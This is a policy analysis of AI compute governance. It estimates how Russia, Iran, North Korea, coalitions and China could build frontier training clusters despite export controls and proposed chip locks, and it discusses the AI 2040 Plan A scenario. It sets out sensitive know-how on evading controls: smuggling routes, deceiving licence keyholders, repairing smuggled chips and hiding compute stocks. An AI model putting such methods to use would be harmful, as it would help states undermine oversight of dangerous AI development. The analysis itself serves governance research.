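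Smuggling may already have brought Russia more computing power than these known clusters contain. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia from India in six months despite American sanctions. If most of them were H100s or similar chips, that one supply line delivered more than five times the computing power of the Yandex and Sber clusters combined, but still only about 6% of the fixed benchmark.

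Trade data show a much larger flow of ordinary chips. Grunewald and Fist also cite a Nikkei Asia analysis, which found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022. Most were conventional chips, which Russia needs for weapons and industry. Sanctions did not cut Russia off from chips, but the data don't show how many accelerators it has.

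### Iran and North Korea

Iran has no fab that could help it rebuild, and its known computers are small. The government unveiled its Simorgh supercomputer in 2021 with a target speed of one petaflop, which about 26 H100s can reach on the TOP500 test. Iran is good at obtaining ordinary foreign chips, and investigators have found many American ones in Iranian drones shot down in Ukraine. But the parts for a drone fit in a small box, while a benchmark cluster would need more than 18,000 servers and 200 MW. Iran already has severe power shortages in summer, and after the strikes of 2026 it could hardly expect a large data centre to survive another round of fighting. It could plausibly get hundreds or a few thousand accelerators, but not enough to meet the fixed benchmark.

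North Korea is poorer and more isolated, but the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $35,000 per chip, that would pay for about 43,000 H100s. Electricity would be harder to find, because the country generates only about 3 GW on average and a benchmark cluster would take 7% of that. UN sanctions also ban the sale of nearly all electronics and machinery to North Korea, so any large shipment would have to pass through China or Russia with at least some official tolerance. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's is more realistic. It would take about 1,200 H100s, costing roughly $42 million.

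### Why diversion does not unlock a chip

Today's export controls stop working once a smuggler gets a chip across the border, because an H100 runs just as well in Moscow as in Texas. A locked chip, wherever it was, would still need new licences from the keyholders, and without them it would run only small jobs.

However, the keyholders might keep signing licences for a smuggled chip if they thought it still belonged to an approved company. Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip designers add location verification, which would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. If the keyholders required such proof before each renewal, a smuggler could not simply keep renewing the licence. Visits by inspectors are weaker protection. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say one defendant lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but were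 already in China.

Deception might therefore keep some locked chips running for a while. It is much less likely to work for 146,000 chips, because the keyholders would have to believe the company was real and approve its frontier training run, and they would presumably check the company closely first.

Smuggling is mainly useful while unlocked accelerators are in circulation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Smugglers could still buy new unlocked chips during that time, but afterward they could get only older ones.

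Memory is a partial exception. HBM would not have a lock, so a state that makes its own processors could still use smuggled stacks. This would help China but not Russia, which has no such processors to pair with them.

### From a pile of chips to a cluster

Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are of little use in large data centres. Its spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not provide "any support or repairs for restricted products", as Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling because tighter rules could reduce its sales, but some of the difficulties of using smuggled chips are real.

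Smuggled chips come in whatever mix is available. Epoch AI estimates roughly half of those that reached China in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation, while most in 2024 were H100s and H200s. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after each step, so fast chips wait for slow ones. If a cluster were half H100s and half A100s and each chip got the same work, the H100s would be idle about two-thirds of the time. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this complicates the software and never balances the load perfectly. Adding up H100-equivalents therefore overstates what a mixed collection can do.

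The chips also need a fast network. A full three-layer network has about five switch ports for each chip, so the fixed benchmark would need about 730,000 ports. That means about 5,700 large switches with 128 ports each, plus several hundred thousand optical modules. Russia doesn't make such equipment in quantity, but China does, so getting it would be a serious obstacle only if China refused to sell it.

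Chips in a smuggled cluster would break regularly. About half of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training came from faulty processors or their memory. At the same rate, the benchmark cluster would have about 3,600 such faults in 100 days. A restart would fix some of them, but for the rest the owner would need spare chips or someone able to repair the broken ones. In July 2025 Reuters found small companies in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, including one that handled up to 500 a month. So lack of support from Nvidia would make a smuggled cluster less reliable and more expensive, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined government.

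### Old chips and friendly suppliers

The strongest reason to doubt that locks would stop Russia is that so many unlocked chips already exist. Nvidia told Axios in *DOJ* (2025) that millions of controlled processors were already in service. Less than 1% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would be enough to meet the fixed benchmark, and the chips smuggled to China were about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. It is uncertain how many unlocked chips would remain after the locks were introduced, but smugglers wouldn't need a large share of them.

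They would have to buy those chips from owners who wanted to keep them, though. Once new unlocked chips were no longer on sale, every government outside the arrangement would be looking for old ones, and prices would rise. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can already cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that premium, the chips alone for the fixed benchmark would cost Russia about $8 to $10 billion. Russia could pay this from its roughly $50 billion in liquid reserves, so the supply of chips would probably limit it before money did.

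Russia's known imports were nearly 9,000 chips in six months, or about 18,000 a year. At that rate, Russia would need about eight years to reach the fixed benchmark if every chip were an H100, or a little over three if every chip were a B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. Russia may well have had other, undiscovered supply lines, which would shorten these times. But the import figure comes from a single report covering only six months, and prosecutors or sanctions officials might close a route once it became public. Older chips would also fail or become outdated while Russia was still collecting the rest.

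China could supply Russia much faster than smuggling could. Russia could afford the roughly $14 billion that a benchmark cluster of Huawei chips would cost, and it has the electricity to run one. It also has stronger reasons than the Gulf states to accept Huawei chips, because it has no American supply to lose. At the end of 2024, President Putin told his government and Sber to work with China on AI.

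The main doubt is whether China would be willing to supply Russia. Chinese AI companies are already short of chips, and Chinese firms have been wary of American penalties. After Washington threatened in December 2023 to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry, several Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. A state-approved sale could get around this caution, but Beijing would have to want a stronger Russia enough to accept the consequences. As with the Gulf states, this route would close if China were a keyholder and kept to the agreement.

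The table gives rough estimates for Russia, assuming that it has no large hidden stock of unlocked chips today.

| Route to the fixed benchmark | Time needed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or another company sells openly | 6 to 18 months | An end to sanctions |
| China sells openly | 1 to 3 years | Beijing's approval and Huawei chips without locks |
| Smuggling while new unlocked chips are on sale elsewhere | 3 to 8 years, if at all | Supply lines that survive for years |
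| Smuggling of older chips only | More than 8 years, if at all | How many old chips leave monitored sites |
| Russian fabs | More than 15 years | Domestic or Chinese lithography machines and new staff |

Russia could therefore reach the fixed benchmark, but most likely with Huawei's chips. Smuggling is a plausible second route only if Russia starts well before a refusal and keeps the chips together. Neither route would be enough for the moving benchmark. Colossus 2 has more than twice the compute of all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in two years, and China is a far bigger market for smugglers than Russia is.

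## What would move a state up or down the ranking?

The estimates so far mostly assume that a refused state has no unlocked chips, works alone and uses lithography machines like today's. Any of these assumptions could be wrong for some states, which would change the ranking. The ranking also depends on how long a few companies and countries dominate chip production.

### Chips left over when control begins

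The AI Futures Project, which made the lithography forecast for China, has also described how governments might find the world's AI chips. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, says the project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, notes that the scenario's main text instead says each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

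The search in the scenario starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year it covers every company with more than about 2,800. Inspectors can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners scrapped the chips. Inspectors find half of these chips using satellite images, and governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

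Even a small share of untraced chips could be enough for a frontier cluster. If 1.5% are untraced, they equal the fixed benchmark once the world has 9.7 million H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI had already counted 17.1 million. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Growth may now be slower because chip production can't keep up with demand, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

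| World stock in H100-equivalents | Leftover at 1.5% | Compared with the fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 146,000 | 1 times |
| 17.1 million (Stanford HAI's count) | 257,000 | 1.8 times |
| 56 million (one year later at 3.3-fold growth) | 850,000 | 5.8 times |
| 280 million (implied by the scenario's figures) | 4.2 million | 29 times |

If these 257,000 chips were spread in the same way as the world's clusters, the United States would have about 192,000, China 38,000 and everyone else 26,000. Only the United States would reach the fixed benchmark, though China would too once the world stock passed about 65 million. China's share of the leftover chips is probably larger than this, because smuggled chips are harder to trace than most and so many of them have gone to China.

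A government could also hide chips. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about ten times the fixed benchmark. That would match Colossus 2 today but be only about a tenth of the largest site expected at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still very uncertain.

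With a hidden stock of this size, China could meet the fixed benchmark without rebuilding. Few other states could do this, because they would need access to a large flow of chips before control began.

Even if inspectors know about an unlocked cluster, the host government can expel them and use it. In the scenario, China guards against this by building its new data centres in Canada, and the United States by building its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy its chips before the other side seized them. Without a similar safeguard, states that host many older chips would move up the ranking. Europe would move furthest, because 9% of its roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be enough for the fixed benchmark. Its wait could fall from years to the weeks or months needed to gather the chips.

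### Coalitions without the United States or China

Taiwan and South Korea could each plausibly reach the fixed benchmark alone within two years. Together they could do it faster, because each could supply what the other lacks, with memory coming from South Korea and packaging capacity from Taiwan. Alexander underestimates both when he writes that all the important chip designers and factories are in the United States, China, or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that no other country can do much with AI.

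FuriosaAI's RNGD chip already combines a TSMC processor with SK Hynix memory. Even if only 28 of these chips fit on a packaging wafer, as with the H100, TSMC could package the 564,000 needed for the benchmark in about six days. As with the Rebel100, the main doubt is whether such a chip could train a frontier model.

Taiwan and South Korea would still depend on foreign machines and materials. Japan could supply most of the materials and many of the machines, including Nikon's immersion DUV scanners. South Korea's Samsung has an 8 nm process that doesn't need EUV, and used it to make the processors for Nvidia's 2020 gaming cards. Japan and South Korea are therefore probably the smallest group that could keep making adequate AI chips for years. They would also need the Netherlands and Germany to continue with EUV.

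The table gives rough times to a first cluster if the United States and China refuse to sell but don't retaliate.

| Group | Main strength | Main gap | Fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and South Korea | Processors, memory and packaging | New machines and materials | 5 to 12 months |
| Japan and South Korea | Older chips that they could keep making | Packaging capacity and design software | 9 months to 2 years |
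| Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany | Most parts of an EUV machine | EUV light source and design software | 9 months to 2 years |
| The same four and Taiwan | Large-scale production | EUV light source and design software | 5 to 12 months |

South Korea is in every group because the only other large HBM maker, Micron, is American and might not help run its plants in Taiwan and Japan if those governments seized them. Every group would also need to replace some American inspection tools.

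The Gulf states and India can't fill any of these gaps, but they could offer money, sites and electricity. Joining a coalition would help them more than any other state, cutting their wait from more than ten years to perhaps one or two. Hamamoto describes another possible coalition. In a branch of the scenario where the United States slows down only briefly, Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would let countries like them run their own frontier projects. Japan and South Korea would have to do nearly all of that group's chipmaking.

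A coalition has reduced its dependence on American technology before. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, partly to avoid relying on American supplies. Their company, Urenco, had plants running by the late 1970s and still exists. But its members were American allies making reactor fuel, and Washington could tolerate that more easily than an attempt to escape a control treaty it supported.

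A Gulf state that paid for a fab in South Korea would risk never receiving its chips. Iran ran a similar risk with Eurodif, France's rival enrichment project. It lent Eurodif about $1 billion in the 1970s in return for a tenth of the output, but the partners fell out after the 1979 revolution and Iran never received any enriched uranium.

American pressure is the most obvious threat to a chip coalition, since most of these states rely on the United States for defence. They could also disagree about who hosts the cluster and who may use it. Every essential supplier has to stay, so the coalition gets more fragile as it grows:

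chance that all stay = p^(n × t)

If each member of a joint project has a 90% chance of staying for a year, two members have a 53% chance of staying together for three years, but five have only 21%. These figures assume that members decide independently. One departure could prompt others, while a shared refusal could keep them together. A Taiwanese and Korean project that finished within a year would have much better odds than a five-country project to replace American suppliers.

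### Faster toolmaking

Several groups want to replace the light source in EUV machines, or the whole machine. xLight, a Californian start-up, is developing a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that makes light by sending electrons through a row of magnets. One laser would supply several ASML machines. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department provisionally agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which aimed to have a prototype in 2028. If the laser works, American fabs could get more output from each machine. But it would hardly reduce American dependence on foreign suppliers, because ASML already makes its light source in San Diego, and the mirrors and the rest of the machine would still come from Europe.

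Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to replace the whole machine with one that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. In October 2025 it published images of printed features about 12 nm wide and said it had raised $100 million. It planned to open its own fab and start production in 2028. The images suggest its method can print fine enough patterns, but a working chip also needs dozens of layers that line up, and a fab has to repeat that alignment on thousands of wafers. IBM spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s without bringing it into mass production. If Substrate succeeds, the United States would fill the one complete gap in its supply chain, and its fabs could keep running much longer after a full cut-off.

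Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have proposed a ring-shaped accelerator that would produce about a kilowatt of EUV light, several times what ASML's production machines have needed. In 2021 they and German colleagues published an experiment at a ring in Berlin that demonstrated the underlying principle. The experiment used a 1,064 nm infrared laser, whose wavelength is almost 80 times that of EUV light, and the electrons kept the required pattern for only one lap. The Tsinghua start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt source in October 2026. Neither source would fix the mirrors, which are the Chinese prototype's main problem.

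AI could speed up all of these projects, but so far it has mostly helped with calculations. TSMC uses Nvidia's software to work out the mask patterns that will print correctly on a wafer. Nvidia says 350 of its H100 systems can replace 40,000 conventional ones for this work. It is much less clear that AI can speed up polishing a mirror or finding out why a machine drifts after a month of use.

A simple formula shows how much this matters:

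new time = old time × (1 − a + a/s)

The time AI could save depends on what share of the work it speeds up and how many times faster it makes that share. AI Futures Project's earliest product-level estimate is that China will need 12 years to get from its 2025 prototype to commercial EUV production. If AI made half of that work ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.6 years. If it sped up only a quarter of the work by the same factor, the total would be 9.3 years. A state refused permission might get some of this help even from locked chips, because the mildest lock designs would let it keep running approved models.

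Faster toolmaking would help China, Japan, Europe and the United States most, because they have toolmakers and fabs where engineers can test new machines. India, the Gulf states and Russia would gain less and could fall further behind.

### How long production stays concentrated

Control over hardware depends on there being few suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) gives the extreme concentration of the supply chain as one reason governments can govern compute. Ansari argues that this opportunity is shrinking and may last only about as long as engineers need to develop and deploy the locks.

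By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, locked chips would displace unlocked ones between autumn 2030 and late 2034 if work on locks had begun at the end of 2026. Forecasts for China's own 7 nm DUV production cluster around 2035. Keyholders might then have about five years, or almost none, before China could expand its output without foreign lithography. Production outside the Western supply chain is already significant. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of AI chips at roughly 6% in 2025.

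The scenario's ten-year window estimates how long a hidden stock of compute would stay tolerable, not how long a state would need to build a fab or a cluster. Alexander reports that a country which had hidden 1.5% of the compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) and gain a decisive advantage.

The AI Futures Project's other estimates allow a rough check. *Suggestions For Further Work* says that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for larger differences:

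slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ r)

r is how many times less compute the hidden project has. Hamamoto reports that one of the scenario's authors expects the final stage of an unrestricted race to take about a year. If the leading developer in such a race had a fifth of the world's compute, a hidden project with 1.5% would have 13 times less and take about 7.5 years. The interval gives a range of 4 to 10 years. If the right comparison is with all the world's compute, the project would take 26 years. Ten years is therefore plausible, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

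Meanwhile, better algorithms would lower the number of chips a state needs for a given model.

### Would the main powers agree?

Critics of *Plan A* think politics is a bigger problem than finding chips. Dave Friedman (2026), in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that two rivals facing a shared danger may still have no deal they can both accept. The scenario lets Chinese companies catch up, which could appeal to Beijing but be unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would have the opposite problem. Friedman also objects that the scenario treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications, although they would bargain over technology and security guarantees.

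*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the scenario gives governments no way to settle disputes, short of threatening to destroy each other's chips. China may also be too confident of catching up to want an invasive agreement. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the current race. The author conceded that China would have less reason to join if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more reason to.

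Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more sympathetic. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says the plan deserves serious consideration, though he doesn't endorse it. He lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" among the main objections, and says anyone who believes them should look for an alternative. The scenario gives its own plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, which makes it a weak forecast, though it can still be a useful recommendation.

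The political objections matter for the ranking because a state left outside the agreement could sell to others. If China stayed out and Beijing approved the sales, the rebuild time for India, the Gulf states and Russia could fall from more than ten years to between one and three.

An agreement could also end before a refused state had finished rebuilding. Friedman cites the scenario's estimate that it would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Europe might need six years to rebuild without willing sellers. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of collapse or serious impairment in that time would be about one in three, so Europe could reasonably decide to wait for the agreement to fail instead of rebuilding.

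If the deal collapsed, whichever state held the most chips would have the advantage. The scenario lets the world's compute grow to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034 while limiting what developers may do with it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this growth would make a race after a breakdown much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Locks would reduce this danger only if they kept working after the keyholders stopped cooperating.

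### Dismantling the supply chain

A rival proposal would remove the ability to make advanced chips. Governments would buy up existing accelerators, close the leading fabs, destroy EUV machines and the equipment used to build them, and break up the teams that understand these machines. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* makes the related argument that states could monitor every facility for advanced AI chips and prevent new ones. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that *Plan A* would work as written but thinks a full shutdown might work. *Plan A* raises the concern that a shutdown agreement would not last.

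Some supporters of dismantling guess that rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier systems again would take 10 to 20 years. EUV took 23 years the first time, and engineers would now know that it can be done, so that estimate is plausible for EUV. It is too long for the fixed benchmark if older fabs survive.

If governments destroyed only EUV machines, China would rise to the top of the ranking, because SMIC makes its best processors with DUV. Taiwan could also return to its older 7 nm process. To hold them back, governments would have to close the 7 nm DUV lines as well. A determined state could still build a cluster with 12 or 16 nm chips, so governments would also have to close those fabs, and perhaps some at 28 nm. These older fabs also make chips for cars, phones and network equipment, so closing them would be much more expensive than ending AI chip production.

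A thorough dismantling programme would set back Taiwan, South Korea and the United States the most, lengthening their rebuilding time from months to many years. Japan and Europe would lose their best tools but keep many of the suppliers needed to make new ones, unless governments closed those too. India, the Gulf states and Russia have little to dismantle, so their own chipmaking would barely change. They would be unable to buy new accelerators, but the leading states would no longer be far ahead of them.

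Dismantling would also make leftover chips much more valuable. The largest legal clusters would shrink or disappear, so a hidden cluster at the fixed benchmark could be among the most powerful in the world until its chips wore out.
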